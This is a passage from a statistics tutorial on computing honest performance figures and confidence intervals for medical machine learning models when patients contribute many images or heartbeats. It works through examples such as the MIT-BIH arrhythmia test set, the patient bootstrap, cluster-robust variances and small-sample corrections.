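The AUC is built from pairs of one diseased and one healthy object, and a tied pair counts as half a success. When the objects are images from several patients, some pairs come from the same patient and others from two different patients. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) splits the metric along this line. The pooled AUC is a weighted average:

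Pooled AUC = w × AUC within patients + (1 − w) × AUC between patients

The weight w is the share of pairs in which both images come from the same patient. It is usually small. If 20 patients have 50 diseased and 50 healthy images each, 20 × 50 × 50 of the 1,000 × 1,000 pairs are within a patient, so w is 5%. In a balanced dataset of K patients, w is 1/K. The pooled AUC therefore mostly measures whether the model ranks one patient's diseased images above other patients' healthy ones.

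A model can have a high pooled AUC even if it cannot tell diseased frames from healthy ones within a patient. Suppose one patient has 9 diseased frames and 1 healthy frame, and another has 1 diseased frame and 9 healthy ones. The model gives every frame of the first patient a score of 0.9 and every frame of the second a score of 0.1. Of the 100 pairs of a diseased and a healthy frame, 81 are ranked correctly, 18 are tied and 1 is ranked wrongly. The pooled AUC is 0.90, although within each patient the model does no better than guessing.

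The pooled AUC can also be lower than the AUC within each patient. Suppose two patients each have 5 diseased and 5 healthy frames. The model scores the first patient's healthy frames 0.6 and diseased frames 0.8, and the second patient's healthy frames 0.1 and diseased frames 0.3. It separates the frames perfectly within each patient, but the pooled AUC is only 0.75 because the second patient's diseased frames score lower than the first patient's healthy ones.

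*Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models* reports a study of people who answered repeated short questionnaires on their phones, in which a model used screenshots to predict whether a person was having suicidal thoughts at that moment. The pooled AUC was 0.83, but the median AUC within one person was 0.70. Replacing every prediction with that person's average prediction, which removes all information about timing, gave a pooled AUC of 0.86. The pooled AUC therefore mostly reflects how well the model identifies people who tend to have such thoughts, and much less how well it predicts when they have them.

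The paper describes this as consistent with the intended use, in which the model first learns each person's baseline during a calibration period. That is fair if the aim is to decide whom to watch, but 0.70 is the relevant figure for sending help at the right moment.

A within-person AUC can be computed only for people who have both positive and negative outcomes. Of the 64 people in the test data, 19 never reported suicidal thoughts and 6 reported them every time, which left 39 people with an AUC. These AUCs were also noisy, since the median participant had only 13 questionnaires in the test set.

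van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, met the same problem one level up, with patients grouped by hospital. They argue that the within-hospital figure matters most when the model supports decisions inside a hospital, such as whom to treat there. Applied to images, the argument favours the within-patient AUC for software that picks out the suspicious frames of one patient's video. For software that decides which patients to call back, the developer can give each patient one score and compute an ordinary AUC with one entry per patient. *Subject Identity Confounds qEEG Emotion Recognition on DEAP and DREAMER*, a study that tries to recognise emotions from EEG, keeps the pooled and the per-participant AUC apart throughout and treats neither as a replacement for the other.

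Within-cluster resampling does not help if the within-patient figure is needed, because each draw contains only one image per patient, so every pair comes from two different patients.

### Only diseased patients count towards sensitivity

If a validation set has 40 patients and 8 of them have the disease, sensitivity is estimated from those 8 patients. A model that detects 7 of the 8 has a sensitivity of 87.5%, with a Wilson interval from 53% to 98%. One more miss would lower the estimate to 75%.

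Scoring by lesion hides how few patients the sensitivity estimate is based on. If the 8 patients with disease have 200 lesions, "sensitivity 88% (176/200)" looks more reliable than "7 of 8". Adding healthy patients does not make the estimate more precise. A hospital that doubles its validation set to 80 by recruiting 40 healthy volunteers still has only 8 patients for estimating sensitivity.

The positive predictive value has a similar limit, the number of patients the model flagged. Each metric therefore has its own sample size, and the total number of patients in the validation set may not be the sample size for any metric a clinician cares about.

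### One woman's heartbeats

The MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database contains 48 half-hour ECG recordings and is one of the databases that American standards require for testing automatic ECG analysers. Researchers usually leave out four recordings of people with pacemakers and split the other 44 evenly into training and test sets. In *A new hierarchical method for inter-patient heartbeat classification using random projections*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2014) count 49,711 beats in the 22 test recordings, of which 1,837 are supraventricular ectopic beats. These are extra beats that start above the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and are hard to detect because they look much like normal beats.

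PhysioNet's *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database Directory* lists the beats of each recording by type. Adding up the supraventricular types over the 22 test recordings gives 1,837 again, so the two counts agree. They are distributed like this:

| Test recording | Supraventricular ectopic beats | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 232 | 1,382 | 75.2% |
| 222 | 209 | 11.4% |
| 202 | 55 | 3.0% |
| 234 | 50 | 2.7% |
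| 100 | 33 | 1.8% |
| 200 | 30 | 1.6% |
| Ten others | 78 | 4.2% |
| Remaining six | 0 | 0% |

Recording 232 comes from a 76-year-old woman whose rhythm was compatible with sick sinus syndrome, a disorder of the heart's natural pacemaker. Her share of the supraventricular beats hardly changes under the official protocol, which ignores the first five minutes of every recording. Of the 1,608 supraventricular beats that remain, 1,167 (72.6%) are hers.

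The 16 recordings with ectopic beats contain 1,837 of them, and 1,382 are from one woman. A model that misses all of her ectopic beats and finds all the others has a pooled sensitivity of 455/1,837, or 24.8%, but its average sensitivity over the 16 recordings is 93.8%. A model that finds only hers has a pooled sensitivity of 75.2% and an average of 6.3%. Pooled sensitivity is therefore about three times as high for the model that works for one patient as for the model that works for the other 15.

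Huang and colleagues report that the model found 1,673 supraventricular beats, a pooled sensitivity of 91.1%. In their results by recording, sensitivity was zero on recordings 103, 219 and 231, which barely affect the pooled figure because they have only ten such beats between them. The model also missed 6 of the 33 in recording 100. Even if it had found every supraventricular beat in the other 12 recordings, the patient average would be at most about 80%.

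If the same model had failed on recording 232, its pooled sensitivity would have been between 16% and 24%. That failure was plausible. The model flags a beat as supraventricular if the gap since the previous beat is less than 0.8 times the average gap in that recording. The woman's average gap was about 1.01 seconds, because her heart kept pausing, and her runs of ectopic beats came at 80 to 90 a minute, with gaps of 0.67 to 0.75 seconds. Those gaps are 0.66 to 0.74 times her average, not far below the threshold. The researchers considered thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9 on the training data. At 0.7, the rule would probably have missed her runs slower than about 85 beats a minute.

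Pooled figures from this test set are therefore a poor basis for ranking methods. *Inter- and Intra-Patient ECG Heartbeat Classification For Arrhythmia Detection* (Mousavi, Afghah and Acharya, 2018) reports a pooled sensitivity of 88.94% for supraventricular beats and compares it with earlier methods' figures, which are as low as 1.8%. With a pooled sensitivity of 88.94%, the method's sensitivity on the beats of everyone except the woman in recording 232 could be anywhere from about 55% upwards. One of the earlier methods found about 496 beats, a sensitivity of 27.0%. These could include every supraventricular beat in the other 15 recordings and almost none of hers, or about a third of hers and none of anyone else's.

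If the results for one person's beats have a correlation ρ of 0.3, the design effect for clusters this unequal is about 321, so the 1,837 beats have an effective sample size of about 6. The number of people new to the model is also slightly smaller than it looks, because recording 202 comes from the same tape as recording 201, which is in the training half.

The patient average is imperfect because it gives every recording equal weight, however few beats it has. Eight of the 16 recordings have fewer than ten supraventricular beats, and three have only one, so the model scores either 0% or 100% on each of those three. One beat in recording 117 counts as much as 1,382 beats in recording 232. An analyst might set a minimum number of beats for including a recording, but should do so before seeing the results, since the cut-off can change the average a lot.

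ECG researchers have had the tools to show both figures for decades. George Moody, who helped to produce these databases, wrote *sumstats* (Moody, 1989), a program that summarises test results in a "Gross" row pooled over all beats and an "Average" row over recordings, with the latter leaving out recordings that have no beats of the relevant type. The protocol it follows, AAMI's *Testing and reporting performance results of cardiac rhythm and ST-segment measurement algorithms* (1998), emphasises results for each recording. In *Evaluating ECG Analyzers*, his guide to these tests, Moody also warns that extrapolating from the databases to real-world performance is risky, since they don't cover the full variety of ECGs that doctors see.

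## Computing an interval that respects patients

The procedures in this section apply to a finished model and a separate validation set. The model runs once on every object, and the analyst records the patient's identifier, the correct answer and the model's output in a table with one row per object. The model's parameters and decision threshold stay fixed from then on, so computing an interval involves no retraining.

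### The patient bootstrap

If an analyst could recruit a thousand different groups of patients and compute the metric on each, the spread of the thousand results would show how precise one study is. Nobody can do that, so the patient bootstrap draws the new groups from the patients already in the validation set. With K patients, the steps are:

1. Draw K patients at random with replacement, so that some come up more than once and others not at all.
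2. Put all the objects of each drawn patient into a new dataset. A patient drawn twice contributes two full copies.
3. Compute the metric on the new dataset exactly as on the original one.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 a thousand times or more.
5. Sort the results and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the 95% interval. The standard deviation of the results estimates the standard error.

The six patients of the previous section, A to F, show what the draws look like. Three possible draws are:

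| Patients drawn | Lesions found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, C, D, F | 66 of 85 | 78% |
| A, A, B, E, F, F | 109 of 115 | 95% |
| B, C, C, C, D, E | 24 of 50 | 48% |

Drawing six patients with replacement from the original six gives only 6⁶ = 46,656 ordered draws, few enough to compute sensitivity for each. About a third of the draws leave out patient C, in whom the model found only 2 of 10 lesions, and about a quarter include C at least twice. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of sensitivity across the draws are 53% and 96%, and the pooled sensitivity is 85%. The naive interval for 68 of 80 lesions runs from 77% to 93%.

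All the objects of a drawn patient stay together because they would arrive together in a real study. A new patient like C would add about eight missed lesions at once. If the analyst drew lesions one at a time, C's misses would scatter across the resampled datasets as if they were unrelated, and the standard error would be the naive 0.040. Keeping patients whole also means the analyst doesn't have to describe the correlation, because the copies preserve it whether it is constant across a patient's images or fades over a recording.

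A patient drawn twice has to count twice because the second copy stands for another patient of the same kind. This is easy to get wrong in code. If a program selects every row whose patient is in the list of drawn patients, it includes each patient only once, however often they were drawn. About 63% of the patients appear in a typical draw, so the program in effect takes subsets of that size, and with many patients its standard errors are about 24% too small. The same error occurs with a patient-averaged metric if the program groups rows by the original identifier and merges the copies. Giving each drawn copy a new identifier prevents the error in both cases.

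Drawing images again within each drawn patient counts some of the noise twice. The study has only some of each patient's images, so a patient's observed accuracy differs from their true accuracy, and the variation between observed accuracies already includes that noise. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Applied Nonparametric Bootstrap with Hierarchical and Correlated Data* calls drawing at both levels a multi-stage bootstrap, as distinct from the cluster bootstrap, which draws only at the top level. With ρ = 0.3, the multi-stage bootstrap makes the interval about 1% wider than the cluster bootstrap does if patients have 100 images each, but about 13% wider if they have two eyes each. For a claim about new hospitals, the analyst draws whole hospitals.

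*Bootstrapping clustered data* (Field and Welsh, 2007) compares bootstrap methods under two models of clustered data. In the random-effect model, all members of a cluster share an effect specific to that cluster. In the transformation model, the correlated values are a transformation of independent ones. The cluster bootstrap gave consistent estimates of the variance under both models, whereas a bootstrap that resamples residuals did so only under the transformation model. Consistent means that the estimate approaches the true variance as the number of clusters grows, so this theoretical result does not guarantee an accurate estimate from six patients.

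The bootstrap's main attraction is that it works for almost any metric without a new formula, including medians and patient-level scores built from several images. The mammography study already mentioned, *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography*, drew 2,000 resamples of patients and kept all the images of each patient. For distinguishing normal from malignant cases, the AUC was 0.806 per image (interval 0.772 to 0.838) and 0.834 per patient (0.781 to 0.883). The study used the same resamples for every model it compared and took the difference within each resample. If a resample happens to contain many difficult patients, both models score lower, and most of that shared effect cancels out of the difference.

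The bootstrap needs patient identifiers, and the metric can be undefined in some resamples. Sensitivity, for example, is undefined in a resample with no diseased patients. This problem arose in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026), which split chest radiographs by hospital, view, age band and race. For the race difference in AUC, a median of only 258 of the 1,000 resamples contained images with and without the finding in every group. One remedy is to resample diseased and healthy patients separately, keeping the original number of each. That works for sensitivity and specificity, but it leaves out some of the variation in accuracy or positive predictive value, which depend on how common the disease is in the sample.

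### A standard error from patient totals

The same uncertainty can be calculated directly, without random draws. For a pooled sensitivity, the analyst compares the number of lesions found in each patient with the number expected if the pooled figure applied to everyone:

| Patient | Lesions present | Lesions found | Expected at 85% | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 38 | 34 | 4 | 16 |
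| B | 10 | 9 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 10 | 2 | 8.5 | −6.5 | 42.25 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4.25 | −0.25 | 0.06 |
| F | 10 | 10 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

The squared differences add up to 61.4. The ratio estimator of the variance divides this sum by the square of the total number of lesions and multiplies it by K/(K − 1):

Variance = (6/5) × 61.4/80² = 0.0115

The standard error is the square root of the variance, √0.0115 ≈ 0.107. The naive formula, which treats the 80 lesions as independent, gives √(0.85 × 0.15/80) ≈ 0.040. A sample of only 0.85 × 0.15/0.0115 ≈ 11 independent lesions would give the same standard error, 0.107, as these 80.

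Patient C contributes 69% of the sum of squares and patient A 26%. A's sensitivity of 95% is not far from the average, but A has so many lesions that even a small difference adds a lot to the sum. Adding lesions from patients like D and E would barely change the result. The differences are slightly too small because the 85% is calculated from the same six patients, so we multiply by K/(K − 1). This factor raises the standard error by about 10% with six patients and by 1% with 50.

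The standard error of the patient average is simpler to compute because each patient contributes one number. The six sensitivities have a standard deviation of 0.307, so the standard error is 0.307/√6 = 0.125. In this example, the patient-averaged sensitivity of 0.81 is therefore even less precise than the pooled one.

An interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.85 runs from 0.64 to 1.06, but sensitivity cannot exceed 1. The usual fix is to compute the interval on the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper limit, and convert the ends back. The standard error on that scale is 0.107/(0.85 × 0.15) = 0.84, and the interval becomes 0.52 to 0.97, almost the same as the bootstrap's 0.53 to 0.96. This method fails if the model finds every lesion, because all the differences are then zero, which makes the standard error zero too.

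Clinical studies have used the ratio estimator for years. *Methods for calculating sensitivity and specificity of clustered data* (Genders, Spronk and colleagues, 2012), a tutorial for radiologists, describes variance adjustment as one of the standard approaches, and the bone-metastasis study used its ratio estimator. In that study, CT found 23 of 41 metastases in seven patients, a sensitivity of 56.1% with an adjusted interval of 43.7% to 68.5%. Allowing for clustering should normally widen an interval, but this one is narrower than the naive interval of about 41% to 71%. The variance estimate is computed from seven differences, and an estimate from so few can come out far too low by chance. Most of these methods share this weakness when there are only a handful of patients.

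### Other metrics from the same calculation

Most common metrics are ratios of two totals, and each patient contributes to both. If patient i adds aᵢ to the numerator and bᵢ to the denominator, then:

Metric = Σaᵢ/Σbᵢ

rᵢ = (aᵢ − metric × bᵢ)/Σbᵢ

Variance = K/(K − 1) × Σrᵢ²

| Metric | Patient's share of the numerator (aᵢ) | Patient's share of the denominator (bᵢ) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct results | All objects |
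| Sensitivity | Diseased objects flagged | Diseased objects |
| Specificity | Healthy objects not flagged | Healthy objects |
| Positive predictive value | Diseased objects flagged | All flagged objects |
| F1 score | 2 × diseased objects flagged | 2 × diseased objects flagged + false alarms + misses |
| Mean Dice score per image | Sum of the patient's Dice scores | Number of images |

The variance computed from patient totals is called the cluster-robust or sandwich variance. The formula for rᵢ comes from the delta method, which replaces a curved function with its tangent at the observed value. For a ratio such as the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number between 0 and 1, the tangent approximates how changes in the numerator and denominator affect the metric. A metric that isn't a simple ratio, such as the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC,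 a correlation between predicted and true labels), needs its own slopes, but the patient totals enter the calculation in the same way.

*Beyond Point Estimates* describes this method for any smooth function of the counts of correct and incorrect results, including metrics for more than two classes. Results within a patient can depend on each other in any way, so the method covers repeated images within visits and visits within patients, as long as the analyst adds up the totals by patient. It does not cover crossed dependence, for example if the same two annotators labelled images from every patient and their habits made different patients' results similar. The published formula omits the factor K/(K − 1) and would give 0.098 for the six patients.

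This calculation takes no noticeable computing time and gives the same answer every time. Readers can also check it if a paper prints the counts for each patient. The calculation relies on the tangent being a good approximation and on the estimate being roughly normally distributed, whereas bootstrap percentiles can follow a lopsided distribution.

Both approaches measure how much the tested model's own errors cluster. This is safer than using a ρ estimated elsewhere, because ρ can differ between models tested on the same patients. In *ObGynLongBench*, language models made two consecutive decisions for each of 240 patients. Claude Haiku 4.5 got the second decision right 61.4% of the time when it had been right about the first and 48.8% when it had been wrong, a correlation of about 0.13. For Gemini 3 Flash, the two figures were 67.3% and 66.7%, so its errors were almost uncorrelated.

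### How well the intervals perform

Hong, Lim and Bae tested their method in *Beyond Point Estimates* by simulating validation sets with a known true performance. Each set had 50, 100 or 200 clusters of 100 to 300 objects. The correlation between objects in a cluster was either the same for all of them or decreased with distance, as it does between video frames. They generated 2,000 sets for each combination and counted how often the 95% intervals contained the true performance.

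These are the results for sensitivity when half the objects were diseased, the true sensitivity was 70% and the correlation setting was 0.8:

| Correlation | Clusters | True standard error (points) | Naive standard error (points) | Coverage of naive intervals | Coverage of cluster-robust intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by the whole cluster | 50 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 19.9% | 94.2% |
| Shared by the whole cluster | 100 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 19.6% | 94.3% |
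| Shared by the whole cluster | 200 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 20.3% | 94.3% |
| Fading with distance | 50 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 74.2% | 94.0% |
| Fading with distance | 100 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 75.8% | 95.3% |
| Fading with distance | 200 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 74.3% | 94.9% |

With the shared correlation, four in five naive intervals missed the true value. Recruiting more patients did not improve their coverage, because the naive standard error stayed too small by the same factor. The cluster-robust intervals did well throughout this setting. Their lowest coverage in the main results was 91.2%, for a three-class F1 score with unequal class sizes and 50 clusters.

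The 0.8 is the correlation between the normal variables the simulation generated, not ρ as defined earlier. Converting those variables into right and wrong answers weakened the correlation. A standard error of 5.0 points with 50 large clusters implies a ρ of roughly 0.6 between results. The human readers of infants' eyes had lower values, 0.3 to 0.4, so with clusters of this size the coverage of naive intervals will usually be somewhat above 20%, though still poor.

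The paper also reanalyses smartphone motion-sensor recordings of 30 people walking, climbing stairs, sitting, standing and lying down. The researchers trained a small model on two people, used three to plan the test and kept 25 for the final evaluation, each with several hundred recordings. They tested whether the model's F1 score, averaged over the six activities, exceeded a benchmark of 0.755. The model scored 0.774.

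| Method | Standard error | 95% interval | p-value | Does the model beat 0.755? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings as independent | 0.004 | 0.765 to 0.782 | below 0.001 | Yes |
| People as independent | 0.020 | 0.734 to 0.814 | 0.181 | Not shown |

The researchers picked the benchmark to suit a small dataset, so the conclusion has no practical meaning, but the two standard errors are real. One is five times the other, so its variance is about 25 times as large. With around 370 recordings per person, a ρ of only about 0.07 is enough to produce this difference.

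### Clustered AUC

A pooled AUC compares each image with many others, including images from other patients, so the patients' contributions to it are not independent. DeLong's method, the standard way to compute the variance of an AUC, accounts for the repeated use of images but assumes that the images are independent. Nancy Obuchowski, a statistician, extended it to clustered data in 1997. Michael and Tian derived the same estimator differently in *The Population and Personalized Areas Under the Receiving Operating Characteristic Curve*, in a form that closely resembles the ratio estimator.

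Let A be the pooled AUC, M the total number of diseased images and N the total number of healthy ones. The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Give each diseased image the share of all healthy images that score below it, counting ties as half. Add up these shares for each patient to get dᵢ.
2. Give each healthy image the share of all diseased images that score above it. Add up these shares for each patient to get hᵢ.
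3. For a patient with mᵢ diseased and nᵢ healthy images, compute rᵢ = (dᵢ − mᵢA)/M + (hᵢ − nᵢA)/N.
4. The variance is K/(K − 1) × Σrᵢ².

The first part of rᵢ is large in magnitude if the patient's diseased images are unusually easy or hard to rank, and the second part is the equivalent for healthy images. Adding the two parts before squaring accounts for the correlation between a patient's diseased and healthy images. If the model gives all of a patient's images high scores, the diseased ones rank well and the healthy ones rank badly, so the two parts partly cancel. A patient with images of only one kind still contributes.

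Cleveland Clinic's *ROC analysis of clustered data with R* provides free code for Obuchowski's method and repeats an example from the 1997 paper. Two readers scored 65 arteries of 36 patients on magnetic resonance angiograms, and 29 of the arteries had significant disease. The first reader's AUC was 0.984 with a standard error of 0.011. The code's interval runs from 0.963 to 1.005, although an AUC cannot exceed 1. Using log-odds gives an interval of 0.942 to 0.996, which stays below 1 and has a lower end about 0.02 further down. The second reader's AUC was 0.985. The standard error of the difference between the two AUCs was 0.007, about half what it would be if the readers had scored different patients.

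Michael and Tian also estimate the average AUC within patients, the measure recommended in the previous section for picking out suspicious frames of one patient's video. Its variance is the variance of the patients' own AUCs divided by K. They simulated studies with 60 clusters of four to seven observations and checked a 95% region for the two AUCs together. In each setting, the region contained the true pair in 90% to 95% of 1,000 simulated studies, and coverage was lower when the AUCs were high.

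If the question is about whole patients, scoring each patient once can make these methods unnecessary. Rutter (1999), in *Methods for Evaluating Mammography Imaging Techniques*, developed a patient-clustered bootstrap for diagnostic accuracy but argued that breast screening should be judged by woman, since it is the woman who is called back for more tests. Rutter proposed one score for each woman. If both breasts have cancer, the score is the lower of the two ratings, which captures a missed cancer. If one breast has cancer, the score is that breast's rating. If neither does, the score is the higher rating, which captures a false alarm. Each woman then has one result, so DeLong's method is valid again. As Rutter noted, this analysis ignores false alarms in the healthy breast of a woman with cancer.

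### Regression

Regression is useful when the analyst also wants to know what affects performance, for example whether sensitivity is lower for small lesions or on an older scanner. The outcome for each diseased object is 1 if the model found it and 0 if not, and logistic regression relates the log-odds of detection to the characteristics of the object and the patient. With no characteristics included, it just estimates sensitivity. Ordinary logistic regression gives naive standard errors, but Genders and colleagues present two extensions that allow for clustering.

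Generalized estimating equations (GEE) fit an average over the population and take the standard errors from the patient totals, much as the ratio estimator does. The analyst chooses a "working" correlation, a guess at how a patient's results relate to each other. The standard errors are still valid in large samples if the guess is wrong. With the "independence" setting and no characteristics in the model, the estimate for the six patients is the pooled 0.85.

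The working correlation also changes the weights. The "exchangeable" setting assumes the same correlation ρ between all results from one patient and gives each patient a weight of mᵢ/(1 + (mᵢ − 1)ρ). If ρ is 0.3, patient A has a weight of 3.1 and patient D 2.3, although A has eight times as many lesions. The estimated sensitivity for the six patients then becomes 0.81, the same as the patient average to two decimals. The choice of working correlation can therefore change the quantity being estimated when performance is related to the number of lesions.

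Random-effects logistic regression gives each patient their own log-odds of success and assumes that these follow a normal distribution. It estimates the spread between patients directly and extends naturally to patients within hospitals. Its main result describes the median patient, for whom performance is usually better than the average over all patients. For example, if the log-odds have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 2, the machine learning model finds 92% of the lesions in the median patient but only about 83% on average, because the difficult patients pull the average down. Reporting the 92% as "the sensitivity" therefore overstates performance. Averaging over the fitted distribution corrects this if the distribution is about right, but a few patients like C can make a normal curve a poor description.

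Genders and colleagues recommend choosing the method and the level of reporting to match the clinical decision. For a single figure with an interval, regression adds assumptions and settings without much benefit over the bootstrap or the ratio estimator. Regression is justified when the goal is to compare kinds of lesion or patient.

### What counting images does to a fairness study

Ignoring clustering makes intervals too narrow, so chance differences between groups of patients can look real. Lotfinia and colleagues compared how 117 models that detect findings such as pneumothorax on chest radiographs performed across groups defined by race, sex, age and insurance. For each model, they computed the AUC, sensitivity and false positive rate (1 minus specificity) in each group, and took the difference between the best and worst groups.

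The measured difference between groups is above zero even if the model works equally well for everyone, because each group's figure contains some chance error. To find out how large the difference would be by chance, the researchers resampled the patients 1,000 times, keeping each patient's images together. In each resample, they subtracted each group's original value from its new value, which removes any real gap between groups, and recorded the difference that remained. They then repeated the analysis treating every image as independent.

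Resampling patients rather than radiographs typically made the chance difference 2.10 times as large for the false positive rate, 1.44 times for sensitivity and 1.18 times for AUC. A difference 2.10 times as large corresponds to a variance about 4.4 times as large. Test patients in the four datasets with identifiers had only 3.3 radiographs on average, so if everyone had the same number, even perfectly correlated results would make the variance only 3.3 times as large. But patients had unequal numbers of radiographs, averaging about nine in one dataset and fewer than two in another. The effect was largest for the false positive rate, probably because most radiographs do not show a given finding, so each patient contributes more images to this metric than to sensitivity.

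The researchers then shuffled the race labels among the patients, keeping all of a patient's images under one label. Any difference between the shuffled groups is due to chance, so a sound test should report a significant difference about 5% of the time. They did this 100 times for 13 findings and two of the image encoders on which the models were built:

| Metric | Significant results, patients resampled | Significant results, images counted |
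|---|---|---|
| AUC | 6.2% | 13.3% |
| Sensitivity | 6.5% | 20.7% |
| False positive rate | 5.2% | 52.0% |

When the researchers counted images, the test found a significant racial difference in false positive rates in about half of the comparisons between shuffled groups, which did not differ. With the real groups, 1,036 of 1,404 differences were significant when the researchers counted images and 911 when they resampled patients. Many of the real differences, particularly in false positive rates, were large enough to remain significant when they resampled patients. Without this second analysis, a significant result from the image count would have been weak evidence, because the same method so often found differences between shuffled groups.

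## When there are only a handful of patients

The patient bootstrap and the robust variance both use the patients in the study to estimate how much patients differ. This works well with a hundred patients. With fewer than roughly 30 to 50, the intervals tend to be too narrow, even if the analyst keeps each patient's objects together. A small sample gives a poor estimate of the spread between patients, and it may include no patients on whom the model performs poorly.

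### What a small sample gets wrong

The table covers the ideal case, in which each patient contributes one score and the scores follow a normal distribution. The last column is for a group that makes up a tenth of all patients, such as people with metal implants.

| Patients | Estimated standard error as a share of the true one (middle 95% of studies) | Coverage of intervals using 1.96 | Chance that the sample contains nobody from a 10% group |
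|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 41% to 160% | 89.3% | 53% |
| 10 | 55% to 145% | 91.8% | 35% |
| 20 | 68% to 131% | 93.5% | 12% |
| 30 | 74% to 126% | 94.0% | 4% |
| 50 | 80% to 120% | 94.4% | 0.5% |

With six patients, the estimated standard error can easily be half the true value, and the data would not show this. Studies that overestimate the standard error don't offset these underestimates, because making an interval too narrow reduces its coverage more than making it too wide by the same amount increases it.

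The last column is more worrying. Suppose a model finds 95% of the lesions in nine out of ten patients and 20% in the rest, so the true patient average is 87.5%. More than half of all six-patient studies would include no difficult patients. Every patient in those studies would score about 95%, giving a narrow interval around 95% that misses the true value. With 20 patients this still happens in 12% of studies, so intervals from any method that relies on the observed spread contain the true value at most about 88% of the time.

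The bootstrap cannot draw a kind of patient that the study never included. For patients A to F, whose lesions the model found with a pooled sensitivity of 0.85, no resample can contain a patient in whom the model found nothing. There are only 462 distinct resamples, ignoring order, and the results depend heavily on how often patient C appears. A randomly drawn resample leaves C out about a third of the time. The bootstrap also lacks the usual small-sample corrections, so with six patients and normally distributed scores, its interval for a patient average is about 30% narrower than it should be.

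### Leaving out one patient at a time

A simple check is to recalculate the estimate without each patient in turn:

| Patient left out | Lesions found by the model | Pooled sensitivity | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 of 80 | 0.85 | |
| A | 30 of 40 | 0.75 | −0.10 |
| B | 59 of 70 | 0.84 | −0.01 |
| C | 66 of 70 | 0.94 | +0.09 |
| D | 63 of 75 | 0.84 | −0.01 |
| E | 64 of 75 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
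| F | 58 of 70 | 0.83 | −0.02 |

Patients A and C matter most, as they did in the variance calculation. Removing A's lesions, which are half of the total, doubles the weight of C's misses. A has high leverage, meaning that a large share of the information comes from that one cluster.

*Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to clustered data in regression, recommends showing these leave-one-out estimates in a table or histogram. If the estimate cannot be computed without one cluster, as when a sensitivity rests on a single diseased patient, the guide advises against believing the original estimate.

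### Widening the interval

The standard remedy for a poorly estimated variance is to replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier from Student's t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, where K is the number of patients. The multiplier is 2.57 for 6 patients, 2.26 for 10, 2.09 for 20 and 2.01 for 50. If each patient contributes one score and the scores are normally distributed, this makes the coverage exactly 95%.

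The justification is weaker for pooled estimates. *Cluster-Robust Inference* notes that one proof of the t result assumes clusters of equal size and a correlation that fades quickly within each cluster. The second assumption rules out the simplest model of clustering, in which all of a patient's images share the same difficulty. The t multiplier is still better than 1.96, but it is only an approximation.

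A larger multiplier only partly makes up for a variance estimate that is too low. In the bone-metastasis study, the adjusted interval for CT, based on seven patients, was narrower than the naive one. If the researchers used a multiplier of 1.96, replacing it with the one for seven patients (2.45) widens the adjusted interval to about 41% to 72%, almost the same as the naive interval.

Analysts can also correct the variance estimate itself. The jackknife goes further than the factor K/(K − 1) by using the leave-one-out estimates:

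Variance = (K − 1)/K × Σ(estimate without patient i − full estimate)²

For the six patients, the squared changes add up to 0.0192, so the variance is 0.0160 and the standard error is 0.127, compared with 0.107 from the ratio estimator. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) reports that the jackknife tends to be more reliable than the standard robust variance, especially when clusters differ a lot, as they do when one patient has 5 lesions and another has 40.

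Here are the intervals for the pooled sensitivity of the same six patients, including one from a method explained below:

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Lesions as independent | 77% to 93% |
| Robust standard error × 1.96 | 64% to 106% |
| Robust standard error × 2.57 | 57% to 113% |
| Patient bootstrap, percentiles | 53% to 96% |
| Robust standard error × 1.96, on log-odds | 52% to 97% |
| Robust standard error × 2.57, on log-odds | 39% to 98% |
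| Jackknife standard error × 2.57, on log-odds | 31% to 99% |
| Sign flipping (wild cluster bootstrap) | 20% to 100% |

The t multiplier pushes the symmetric interval even further past 100%, so the multiplier should be used on the log-odds scale. The log-odds intervals extend much further below the estimate than above it, as expected when the estimate is close to its maximum.

### The wild cluster bootstrap

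The wild cluster bootstrap is popular in economics, where researchers often have data from only a few states or firms. It keeps every patient in the sample and randomly reverses the direction of each patient's deviation from a hypothesised value. In its simplest form, the analyst:

1. Picks a candidate value for the true sensitivity, say 50%.
2. Subtracts the number of lesions expected at that value from the number found in each patient. For A to F, the differences are +18, +4, −3, +2.5, +1.5 and +5, which add up to 28.
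3. Reverses the signs of whole patients in every possible combination. Six patients give 2⁶ = 64 combinations.
4. Counts how many combinations have a total at least as far from zero as 28. Here there are 8, so the p-value is 8/64, or 12.5%.

The p-value is above 5%, so 50% stays in the interval. Repeating this for other candidates gives the whole interval.

With six patients, the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or 3.1%, because every combination has a mirror image. The next smallest is 4/64, or 6.3%, so at the 5% level the method can reject a candidate only if all six patients lie on the same side of it. The interval therefore runs from the worst patient's sensitivity to the best patient's, here 20% to 100%. With five patients, the smallest possible p-value is 6.3%, so the method cannot reject any candidate at the 5% level and the interval is 0% to 100%.

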